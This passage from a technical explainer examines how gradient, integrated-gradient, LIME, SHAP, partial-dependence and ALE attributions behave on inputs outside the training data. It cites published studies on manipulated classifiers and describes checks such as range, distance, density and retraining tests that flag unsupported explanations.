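To find out how much noise the correction removes, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the space of valid inputs at each position. The correction changes nothing when the angle is zero and removes the whole gradient when it is 90 degrees. They concluded that the gradients mostly align with the data, but the alignment looks weaker when compared with random directions. The last column below gives the share of large angles for a random direction in four dimensions.

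| Angle greater than | Positions in the trained networks | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

An earlier version of the work, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), reports that the angles had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees at positions that matter for the prediction. Random directions would give 32.5 degrees. The angles varied more at positions that do not matter, where leftover slopes can create false signals.

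Both studies tested the correction on artificial DNA in which the researchers had planted patterns, so they knew which positions should score highly. They trained four types of network, each from 50 random starts, and the correction brought explanations closer to the truth for every type. The 2023 paper calls the improvement substantial, while Majdandzic and Koo call it "small, but significant" and explain why it is limited. If similarity to the truth is measured as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the correction can raise it at one position by at most 1 − cos α, where α is the gradient's angle to the valid inputs. This limit is 0.09 at 25 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees, so most positions gain little and a minority gain a lot.

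Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to larger angles. This fits the leftover-weight explanation, even though they trained with Adam and slight weight decay.

The correction completely removes a known off-manifold direction. The slope that remains may still lack support from the data, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the space of valid inputs. For example, a network could add a multiple of x(1 − x) to its output, where x is the feature for A. The expression x(1 − x) is zero for every real sequence, since x is always 0 or 1, but its slope is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1. Subtracting the mean removes only a quarter of that slope.

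### How closely ordinary gradients follow the manifold

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of an attribution lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of its projection onto that space by its full length. The result is 1 if the attribution lies entirely along the manifold and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a random vector, the expected value is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is now the number of pixels.

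One experiment used artificial digits of 1,024 pixels generated from only 10 underlying numbers, so the manifold of possible images was known exactly. An explanation's score is the length of the part that lies along the manifold, divided by the explanation's full length. A random vector would score about 0.1. For a classifier with over 99 per cent accuracy, the gradient scored 0.31 on average, which means that only about 10 per cent of its squared length lies along the manifold. Gradient × input scored 0.40. Robust training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training data, raised the gradient's score to 0.68. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient × input all scored higher than the plain gradient on six datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal scans.

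Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare attributions without telling them what the images were. Participants found the part in the tangent space more structured than the perpendicular part in all 580 comparisons where they made a choice. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they preferred the one with more of its length in the tangent space by 315 to 143. This shows that the perpendicular part looks like noise to people. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the network, so Bordt and colleagues treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

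Measurements during training complicate the view that the off-manifold slope is left over from the starting weights. Under Adam, alignment with the data manifold began at the level of a random vector, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. If the off-manifold slope were only a fixed remnant, alignment could fall only if the slope along the manifold shrank.

The curvature of the data manifold can also explain off-manifold slopes, because a direction perpendicular to the data at one input can lie along the data at another. Examples near the second input can then change the slope in that direction at the first, though they provide no evidence about it. Bordt and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network can classify perfectly while its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for almost half of all inputs.

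*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* reports that gradients become more aligned as training proceeds. It measures their alignment with a single flat space fitted to all the data, which ignores curvature, so both results can be correct.

### Problems with projection

Outside cases such as DNA, projection is only as good as the estimate of the manifold. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) proves that one estimator converges to the correct tangent space with noisy data, but only if the noise shrinks fast enough as the sample grows. Anders and colleagues have no proof for an autoencoder with any reconstruction error. Better generative models do not necessarily help, because Bordt and colleagues note that the best ones need nearly as many latent dimensions as there are pixels. The tangent space then includes almost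 every direction, so projection removes almost nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* raises a similar concern about perturbation methods that use a generative model to stay on the manifold, since that model also needs to be validated.

The result also depends on the units, because changing the scale of one feature changes which directions are perpendicular. For the woman in the loan example, the projected gradient × input attributions are 0.043 for income and 0.007 for taxes. If the bank recorded taxes in units a tenth as large, so that the tax figure was 4 times the income figure, the attributions would be 0.003 for income and 0.047 for taxes. Most of the credit would move from income to taxes without any change in the model's decisions. The original model never used taxes, so neither division is faithful to it.

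Projection also leaves slopes along the manifold unchanged, so it does not correct the one-sided estimates at the end of a feature's range.

Finally, projection hides real sensitivities of the network. If the government raises the tax rate from 40 to 41 per cent, the taxes of the woman in the example rise from 0.2 to 0.205. The original model still gives her a 30 per cent probability of approval, but in the manipulated model the extra term becomes 1000 × (0.2 − 0.205) = −5, which lowers her probability to 0.3 per cent. The projected explanations of the two models were identical before the change. Anyone who took the manipulated model's ordinary gradient literally would have expected the drop, because that gradient has a weight of −1000 on taxes.

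## Explanation methods that test the network on inputs outside the data

Some explanation methods run the network on artificial inputs, which can lie far outside the training data even when the input being explained is typical. A loan applicant may have an ordinary age, income and debt, yet the explanation of their score may depend on the network's output for an artificial applicant with no income, or one who is 25 years old with 40 years of work. The training data largely determines the network's output for the real applicant, but not for the artificial ones.

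### Two networks that agree on the whole training set

Suppose that a dataset has two features, both between 2 and 4, and that the training examples fill this square evenly. Two networks, C and D, fit the examples perfectly:

f_C(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂

f_D(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 3 max(0, 2 − x₁)

The extra term in D is zero whenever x₁ is at least 2, so the networks have equal outputs throughout the square. At (3, 3), the center of the data, they also have the same gradient, (1, 1).

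Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) follows the path (3α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. For the first two thirds of the path, both features are below 2, and the slope of D with respect to x₁ is 1 − 3 = −2. For the last third, the slope is 1. The average is (2/3)(−2) + (1/3)(1) = −1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives x₁ an attribution of −3. The slope with respect to x₂ is 1 throughout, so x₂ gets an attribution of 3.

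| Method | Inputs it uses | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | The line from (0, 0) to (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| Setting one feature to zero | (3, 3), (0, 3) and (3, 0) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| Shapley values with zeros as replacements | As above, plus (0, 0) | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 2) | The line from (2, 2) to (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

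All these attributions are faithful. For example, raising x₁ from 0 to 3 lowers D's output by 3. But the data supports neither the −3 nor the more natural-looking 3 for network C, because no training example has x₁ below 2. Checking completeness does not reveal this, because D outputs 6 at both ends of the path and its attributions add up to zero, as they should.

Near the edge of the data, integrated gradients was more reliable than the plain gradient because only a small part of its path lay outside the data. Here the plain gradient is more reliable, because it uses only the input, while two thirds of the path for integrated gradients lies outside the data.

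### Occlusion

Occlusion extends the earlier test of setting one feature to zero. It can replace a whole patch of a photograph and use values other than zero. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) found in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* that the result depends on the replacement value. They tested networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, keeping the two pixels of each test image that ranked highest by the gradient of the loss and replacing the other 782. The networks still classified 99.5 per cent of the images correctly when the replacement was the average pixel value of the dataset, and 78.7 per cent when it was the lowest value in the image.

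The ranking used each image's correct label, so the choice of pixels revealed part of the answer. This may explain how two pixels could be enough. The 21-point gap, however, comes only from the replacement value, and both values are common ways to represent a missing pixel.

For text, occlusion often means replacing a word with a placeholder. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a network trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only the placeholder, which never appeared in that training. The network's output for the placeholder therefore depends on the random seed, the training settings and whatever the network learned before that training. Every explanation of this network compares its output for a word with this arbitrary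 output.

Hase and colleagues tested how unfamiliar such inputs are by training further networks on ordinary text plus copies with 50 to 95 per cent of the words removed. On test inputs with missing words, these networks were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than networks with standard training. Much of the standard networks' loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the inputs rather than from missing information. The extra training reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

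More natural replacements did not help in the same study. When a language model filled the gaps with plausible words, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's. A plausible word can change the meaning of a sentence, so an input can resemble the training data and still poorly represent a sentence with a word missing.

### LIME

LIME creates random variants of an input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the variants closest to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. For numerical features, LIME usually creates the variants by adding independent noise to every feature.

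This has little effect on the comparison between C and D. Each feature has a standard deviation of 0.58, and normally distributed noise of that size moves x₁ below 2 in about 4 per cent of variants. Even without the distance weights, the coefficient of x₁ in D would be about 0.88 instead of 1.

The problem is much worse when features are correlated. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, the data had a standard deviation of only 0.22 across the diagonal. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature spreads the variants equally in all directions. About half of the variants of the central point (0, 0) lie more than three of the data's standard deviations from the diagonal, where only 0.3 per cent of real examples lie.

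Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this difference. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and started with a classifier that predicted reoffending from race alone. They then trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to tell real defendants from LIME's variants. The combined classifier used race for inputs the forest judged real and a meaningless decoy feature for all others.

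On held-out defendants, the combined classifier always made the same decisions as the racist one, yet LIME ranked the decoy feature as most important for all of them. For one defendant, the coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0, and that of the decoy from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked with an off-the-shelf random forest, so the variants LIME generates must be easy to distinguish from real defendants. The experiment does not show how often LIME's explanations are misleading for classifiers that were not designed to fool it.

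### Shapley values with independently replaced features

The scores that SHAP calculates, called Shapley values, require an output v(S) for every subset S of the features, with the rest missing. A network needs a value for every feature, so the usual version of SHAP fills in the missing ones from training examples and averages:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

Here x_S is the explained input's values for the features in S, and X_rest is a training example's values for the other features. The method doesn't check whether these values are plausible together. With 10 features there are 1,024 subsets, and all except the full set and the empty set mix values from different people. For example, the method can combine one applicant's age of 25 with another applicant's 40 years of work.

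If the features are independent, the mixtures are harmless. Any mixture of two points in the square is another point in the square, so C and D get equal Shapley values when the replacements come from the training data rather than being set to zero.

Slack and colleagues also attacked SHAP. With one decoy, they stopped it from ranking race first for 84 per cent of held-out COMPAS defendants, and with two decoys for 67 per cent. SHAP was harder to deceive partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. The classifier built to deceive SHAP also decided some real cases differently from the racist one, agreeing with it on 91 per cent of held-out COMPAS defendants and only 75 per cent of communities in a crime dataset.

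Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, made a simpler change to a model that output x₁, one of two features with a correlation of 0.85. They added 5x₂ to the output only outside a region estimated to hold 99.9 per cent of the data. The test error stayed at zero, yet x₂ received a larger Shapley value than x₁ for more than half of 500 test points.

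### Partial dependence plots and permutation

A partial dependence plot shows how the network's average output changes with one feature. For each value v on the horizontal axis, the method sets the feature to v in every training example, runs the network on the modified examples, and averages the outputs.

In the example with a correlation of 0.95, this produces mostly unrealistic inputs even at ordinary values of x₁. When x₁ is 1.5, 95 per cent of real examples have an x₂ between about 0.8 and 2.0. The plot pairs x₁ = 1.5 with every value of x₂ in the dataset, and only 19 per cent of those values fall in that interval. The other 81 per cent of the inputs being averaged are combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

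Permutation importance can also test the network on inputs outside the data. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the network's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also records sex would test the model on as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

Their simulation used ten features and an output that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise, so the correct ranking was known. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, neural networks, random forests and linear models all ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the networks and forests ranked both above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, because a linear model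 that fits the data along the diagonal also predicts correctly in the empty corners.

In a smaller simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden units, to predict an output that depended only on x₁, which was again strongly correlated with x₂. The networks' outputs differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. Nobody had manipulated these networks, so ordinary training is enough to make partial dependence and permutation unreliable.

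Hooker and Mentch judge that gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation because both examine the model close to real inputs. But the attack by Slack and colleagues shows that LIME does extrapolate. Whether gradients do depends on the direction in which the input changes, as the previous section showed with the bank's very large slope for taxes.

### Changing activations inside the network

The same problem can arise in hidden layers. To find out what a hidden unit does, researchers may set its activation to zero, scale it, or replace it with its value from another input. Training fits the later layers only to activations that the training examples produce. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 4 and 8 for the examples in the square, and the later layers compute h + 3 max(0, 4 − h). The output equals h for every training example. But setting h to zero at the input (3,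 3) raises the output from 6 to 12, as though the unit had been lowering the output. Copying h from another training example keeps it between 4 and 8, but in a network with many hidden units, replacing some and keeping others can create a combination that no real input produces. Hase and colleagues tested one such change at the input layer of a language model, which turns each word into a list of numbers. Setting a removed word's numbers to zero reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder did.

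### Baselines and paths within the data

The simplest remedy for integrated gradients is to use a baseline from the training data. In the table, a baseline of (2, 2) gives (1, 1) for both C and D, and a feature that the network ignores still gets zero. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that attributions become unreliable when the baseline is far from the data. Of the baseline comparisons they review, one found that average images gave better results than all zeros, while another found no clear winner among zeros, noise, blurred images and the most distant possible image.

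Choosing a baseline from within the data changes what the explanation measures. With a baseline of zero, the explanation measures the effect of a feature's whole value, but with an average applicant as the baseline, it measures only the effect of the feature's difference from the average. If the average is (3, 3), an input at (3, 3) gets an attribution of zero for both features, even though both contribute to its output of 6. The average can also be an unrealistic input, like the average age of 45 in the dataset with no patients between 30 and 60.

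Averaging over many real examples as baselines avoids that, but using 100 baselines with 50 gradient evaluations each takes 5,000 evaluations. Morasso and colleagues propose giving each input its own baseline, chosen on the border between two classes, where the network scores both equally. They tested this only on synthetic data, and such a border can run through a region with no examples.

Even with a real example at each end, a straight path can leave the data, as it does between the two points on a circle in the earlier example. A path γ(t) that follows the curve stays within the data, and the attribution becomes

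∫ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. The attributions still add up to the change in output, and an ignored feature still gets zero. The cost is that someone has to model the manifold and choose a route, and different routes can divide the credit differently.

Following the manifold also doesn't remove the effect of slopes across it that the data don't support. In the bank example, the straight path from zero already stays on the manifold, yet integrated gradients gives income and taxes huge scores with opposite signs in the manipulated model. A path along the manifold therefore needs to be combined with projection onto the tangent space.

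### Conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones. If the explained applicant is 25, the method averages only over the years of work that 25-year-olds have. In symbols,

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the network's average output among inputs that share the explained input's values for the features in S. Because the calculation uses only realistic inputs, C and D must receive the same values, and so must the bank's original and manipulated models.

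This gives conditional Shapley values a guarantee that gradients lack. Suppose the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε at every input that can occur. Each v(S) is an average of such outputs, so it also differs by at most ε between the networks. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, so it differs by at most 2ε. So retraining that hardly changes the outputs on realistic inputs also hardly changes these attributions. The guarantee is weakest where realistic inputs are rare, because retrained networks can disagree there.

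The price is that features the network ignores can receive credit. Take a model whose output is just x₁, and let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing x₂ alone changes the expected output to ρx₂, while adding x₂ when x₁ is already known changes nothing. The Shapley value averages these two cases:

φ₂ = ρx₂/2 and φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2

With ρ = 0.85, the attributions for the input (1, 1) are 0.575 for x₁ and 0.425 for x₂, although the model never uses x₂. According to these formulas, x₂ should rank first for about 32 per cent of inputs. Taufiq and colleagues ran this case on 500 points, and x₂ ranked first for more than 30 per cent of them. If ρ is 1, each feature gets half of the credit, so income and taxes in the bank example would always have equal attributions.

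Conditional averages are also hard to calculate. For a linear model with normally distributed features, the exact calculation by Chen and colleagues takes time proportional to d³2ᵈ for d features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Their approximation took six hours on a 2018 laptop in an experiment with 1,000 genes. For other models, a common approach is to train a second network to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. Taufiq and colleagues consider this even harder than training the original. Errors in the second network add to the errors in the explanation.

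### Restricting Shapley values to a region

Taufiq and colleagues proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. It replaces features independently, as ordinary SHAP does, but discards every artificial input outside a chosen region, such as the smallest region that contains 99.9 per cent of the data. Changes to the network's outputs outside that region therefore don't affect the attributions.

In the test with a correlation of 0.85, the results were as follows:

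| Method | Ignored feature ranked first, original model | x₂ ranked first after the change outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 0% | More than 50% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | Not reported as a figure |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The 4 per cent arises because discarding some of the artificial inputs makes the replacements for x₁ depend on x₂. The figure would have stayed at 4 per cent if the method's region had exactly matched the one used for the change, so the rise to about 10 per cent probably comes from errors in estimating the region.

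Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the attack on COMPAS, with decoys correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a decoy first. Both independent replacement and conditional Shapley values ranked a decoy first more often than race. However, the test favoured ManifoldShap because the method chose which inputs to discard using the same estimated region that determined where the classifier switched to the decoys. A real auditor would not know the region a developer had used.

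A larger region brings the results closer to ordinary SHAP, while a smaller one gives more protection but makes the attributions depend more on correlations. If taxes always equal 0.4 times income, independently chosen values of the two almost never fit that relationship, so the region has to include a margin around the data. Within a narrow margin, fixing one feature almost fixes the other, and the feature the network ignores again gets about half the credit.

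Weighting by density instead of setting a cutoff can miss the only feature a model uses. An earlier method, which Taufiq and colleagues discuss, explains the product of the model's output and the data density. For the model exp(x₁²/2) and two independent standard normal features, the density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model's output, so the method gives x₁ a score of zero although the model depends only on x₁.

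### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, is an alternative to partial dependence plots that changes each example only slightly. It divides the feature's range into narrow intervals with borders z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each interval, it takes only the examples that fall inside it, moves the feature to the upper border and then to the lower one, and averages the difference between the two outputs. The plot adds these average differences from left to right:

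ALE(x) = sum, over the intervals up to x, of the average of f(z_k, other features) − f(z_{k−1}, other features)

With intervals 0.1 wide, no example moves by more than 0.1, whereas a partial dependence plot can move an example across the feature's whole range. A feature that the network doesn't use gets a flat line at zero, because the two outputs in each difference are equal.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts ALE among the methods that extrapolate to some extent. Even a short step can leave the data if the data is very thin in that direction. In the bank's manipulated model, raising income slightly while holding taxes fixed gives a slope of 400.1 however narrow the intervals are, so the ALE plot for income would climb by 400.1 across its range instead of by 0.1.

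ALE also describes a feature's average effect, not its contribution to one prediction. Narrower intervals contain fewer examples, and because the plot is a running total, an error in one interval shifts every later point.

The corresponding remedy for permutation importance is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the result to the original scale. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if correlations between the converted features fully describe how the features depend on one another.

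Shuffling a feature only among values consistent with the other features gives no credit to features the network ignores, but it also lowers the measured importance of features the network uses. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that a feature's importance becomes proportional to the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the original, so the importance of each falls by 81 per cent. If taxes follow exactly from income, nothing remains to shuffle, and both features score zero even if the network relies heavily on them. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing such features together and retraining the model, which measures their joint importance but requires another training run.

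### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether the values that replace missing features should respect correlations between features. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the data and being true to the model.

The argument for replacing features independently is that a network's output depends only on the features it uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued for this approach in almost all applications in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes their reason as being that conditional values confuse association with causation. Learning that an applicant pays high taxes suggests a high income, but changing the tax figure in the computer does not change the income figure. An engineer checking whether a faulty sensor affects a network's output needs a score of zero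 if the network ignores that sensor. Independent replacement guarantees this, while a conditional method may give the sensor a nonzero score because it correlates with others.

Chen and colleagues tested the two approaches on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the ranking from independent replacement. But the result follows from the arithmetic of a linear model. There, the Shapley value with independent replacement is

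φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. This is exactly the change in the model's score (before its conversion to a probability) when feature i moves to its average and the others stay fixed. The experiment confirms that this method predicts what happens when someone edits one number in the application. It does not establish that a person could change one feature of their life while all the others stayed the same.

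The argument for keeping explanations within the data is that two networks with equal outputs at every possible input make the same decisions, so any difference between their explanations concerns inputs that nobody will ever submit. For this reason, Frye and colleagues favour explanations that stay on realistic inputs in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a similar argument from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on financial risk, that replacing features independently can produce implausibly large attributions when the features are highly correlated. The scores of 200.05 and −200 for the bank's manipulated model fit that description.

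Giving credit to features the model ignores can be useful. Chen and colleagues note that if a lender removes race from its model but keeps features that correlate with it, conditional values can still give race a score, revealing that the model depends on race indirectly. A simple correlation analysis could also reveal this.

Their second experiment supported using conditional values for scientific discovery. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than independent replacement did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had skipped.

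An elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features, brought much of the same benefit. It recovered more genes than the lasso, even with independent replacement, and took seconds to fit instead of hours. Spreading credit among correlated genes helps produce a shortlist for laboratory tests, but it cannot show which gene in a group causes the response.

Independent replacement therefore suits debugging and other questions about one deployed model, while conditional values suit scientific discovery, as long as the user reads a high score as evidence of association. An auditor looking for discrimination can't rely on either method alone. Slack and colleagues hid a model's use of race from independent replacement by changing how the model behaved outside the data, and Taufiq and colleagues found that conditional values often ranked correlated decoy features above race.

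## How to detect an explanation that the data does not support

An attribution looks the same whether or not the training data supports it. Networks C and D gave one feature scores of 3 and −3, and users cannot tell from either score that no training example constrains it. Users therefore need separate checks. The checks that need little compute compare the input with the training data, and the one that needs the most trains the network several more times. Researchers designed most of these checks to detect unreliable predictions, so they need some adjustment to detect unreliable slopes.

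### Range checks

The simplest check flags a feature if its value is below the smallest or above the largest value in the training data. An input just inside the range passes, even though its slope depends on examples from one side only. For slopes, a more useful check counts the training examples within a distance h on each side of the value and reports the smaller count. Suppose incomes in the training data end at 400,000 dollars and an applicant earns 390,000. If h is 20,000, there might be six examples below and one above, so the check reports one. This check also detects the gap in the patient data described earlier, since the training data has no patients within ten years of age 45.

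Range checks examine one feature at a time, so they miss unusual combinations. They also miss directions in which the data never varies, such as a change in taxes at a fixed income. Statisticians look for such directions with the variance inflation factor:

VIFᵢ = 1 / (1 − Rᵢ²)

Rᵢ² is the share of feature i's variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. In a linear model, correlation with the other features multiplies the variance of feature i's coefficient by 1/(1 − Rᵢ²). For two features with a correlation of 0.95, this factor is 10.3, which makes the coefficient's standard deviation 3.2 times as large. If taxes always equal 0.4 times income, the factor is infinite. The factor is only a guide for networks, because a network's slope is not a regression coefficient. It also misses curved relationships. If x₂ always equals x₁² and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around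 zero, the linear regression gives an R² of zero even though x₁ determines x₂.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A distance check standardises the features, measures how far the input is from its nearest training example (or from its k nearest, on average), and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between each training example and its nearest neighbour.

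Spatial prediction has an established version of this check. Ecologists and soil scientists train models on field sites and then use them to map whole regions or continents. In 2021, Meyer and Pebesma proposed marking an area of applicability on such maps, where a dissimilarity index stays below a threshold:

DI(x) = (distance from x to the nearest training site) / (average distance between training sites)

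Distance here means the difference in predictors such as rainfall and elevation, with each predictor weighted by its importance in the model. The threshold is the largest index among the training sites, excluding outliers. For this step, a site's nearest neighbour must come from a different cross-validation fold, one of the groups into which the modeller splits the data for testing. Without that rule, tightly clustered sites would make the threshold too strict.

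Weighting predictors by importance works better for checking predictions than for checking explanations. If the model ignores a predictor throughout the training data, that predictor's weight is close to zero, so an input with an extreme value of it can pass the check. The model's slope at that input may still be arbitrary, because a ReLU unit that is off for every training example may switch on there.

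Distance checks also ignore direction, so they miss unsupported slopes such as the one for taxes. Distances become less informative as features are added. With 100 independent standard normal features, the distance between two random examples averages about 14, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so even an example's nearest neighbours are far away.

### Density checks and the applicability domain in chemistry

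Chemists who predict the properties of compounds call the region where a model is reliable its applicability domain. The OECD's validation principles for such models, agreed in 2004, ask developers to define one. Besides the bounding box and the other definitions that Sahigara and colleagues compared, a common measure is the leverage, which depends on the Mahalanobis distance D described earlier:

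h(x) = 1/n + D² / (n − 1)

The usual warning level for leverage is 3p/n, where n is the number of training compounds and p is the number of coefficients in a linear model, including the constant. For 378 compounds and five features, the level is 0.048, which corresponds to a D of about 4.1. In a linear model, leverage times the noise variance equals the variance of the fitted value, but leverage does not measure the uncertainty of the slope, which is the same at every input.

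For images and text, distances between raw inputs reveal little about content, so researchers usually measure distance in a hidden layer. If e(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the score is

min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average activation for class c and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe such scores as among the most effective for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but found that their performance varied greatly from one network to another. The lengths of the activation vectors varied too much for the formula's assumption of a normal distribution. Rescaling every vector to length 1 improved the results consistently across 44 networks.

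Range checks work in hidden layers too. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) sort the training images of each class into clusters and record the smallest and largest value of each hidden measurement in each cluster. These ranges form a box for each cluster, and a new image's score is the number of its measurements that fall outside the box that fits it best. For fully connected ReLU networks, they cluster examples by which units are on, so each box covers relatively few of the network's linear pieces.

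All these hidden-layer checks depend on what the network has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could pick out dogs. The AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped. With larger networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most informative directions in the hidden layer raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worked poorly for others.

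Hidden-layer checks have a further weakness when the aim is to test an explanation. If c is the network's final step, so that f(x) = c(e(x)), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ ∇c(e(x))

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to the input features. The check uses e(x), but the gradient also depends on J(x), so two inputs with identical activations can have very different gradients. In the bank's manipulated model, a hidden unit that computed 0.4 × income − taxes would be zero for every real applicant. Its activation would look normal while it contributed a slope of −1000 for taxes.

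### Disagreement between separately trained networks

Retraining is a more direct test of whether the data supports an explanation. The user trains M networks with different random seeds, and preferably on different samples of the data, then applies the same attribution method to the same input in each network. For each feature, the user compares the standard deviation of the M scores with their average and counts how many scores have the same sign.

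Comparing predictions is not enough. Suppose five networks score a loan applicant whose income of 100,000 dollars is the highest in the training data. With income in units of 10,000 dollars, the applicant is at x = 10:

| Network | Prediction at x = 10 | Slope for income | Gradient × input | Prediction at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 5.62 |
| 2 | 4.98 | −0.20 | −2.0 | 4.58 |
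| 3 | 5.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.21 |
| 4 | 4.99 | −0.40 | −4.0 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.50 |

At x = 10, the five networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.016, or 0.3 per cent of their average. Their slopes average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and two of the five slopes are negative. At x = 9.8, the networks predict between 4.95 and 5.07, so it would be hard to tell them apart using outcomes with noise of 0.1. At x = 10, only a check on the attributions raises a warning. A check on predictions would raise one at x = 12, where their standard deviation grows to 0.61 if the last linear piece continues that far.

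The five networks don't show the direction of income's effect, and their average slope of 0.01 is not evidence that income has no effect. Even if all five slopes had the same sign, that would be weak evidence of a direction. Five random signs all agree 6 per cent of the time, so among 50 features with arbitrary slopes, about three would have the same sign in all five networks by chance.

Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, divided a dataset's training images into 2, 4, 8 or 16 separate parts, trained a network on each part, and correlated the networks' predictions and explanations on test images. As the parts got smaller, agreement fell faster for explanations than for predictions. Training on separate parts of the data is a stricter test than retraining with new random seeds, because it also shows how much an explanation depends on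 the particular training examples. But each network is trained on at most half of the data, so the test probably overstates the disagreement between networks trained on all of it.

Choi and Farnia also proved that an upper bound on the error of gradients for new inputs is larger than the standard bound for predictions, by a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights in each layer. A larger upper bound does not mean the error itself is larger, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

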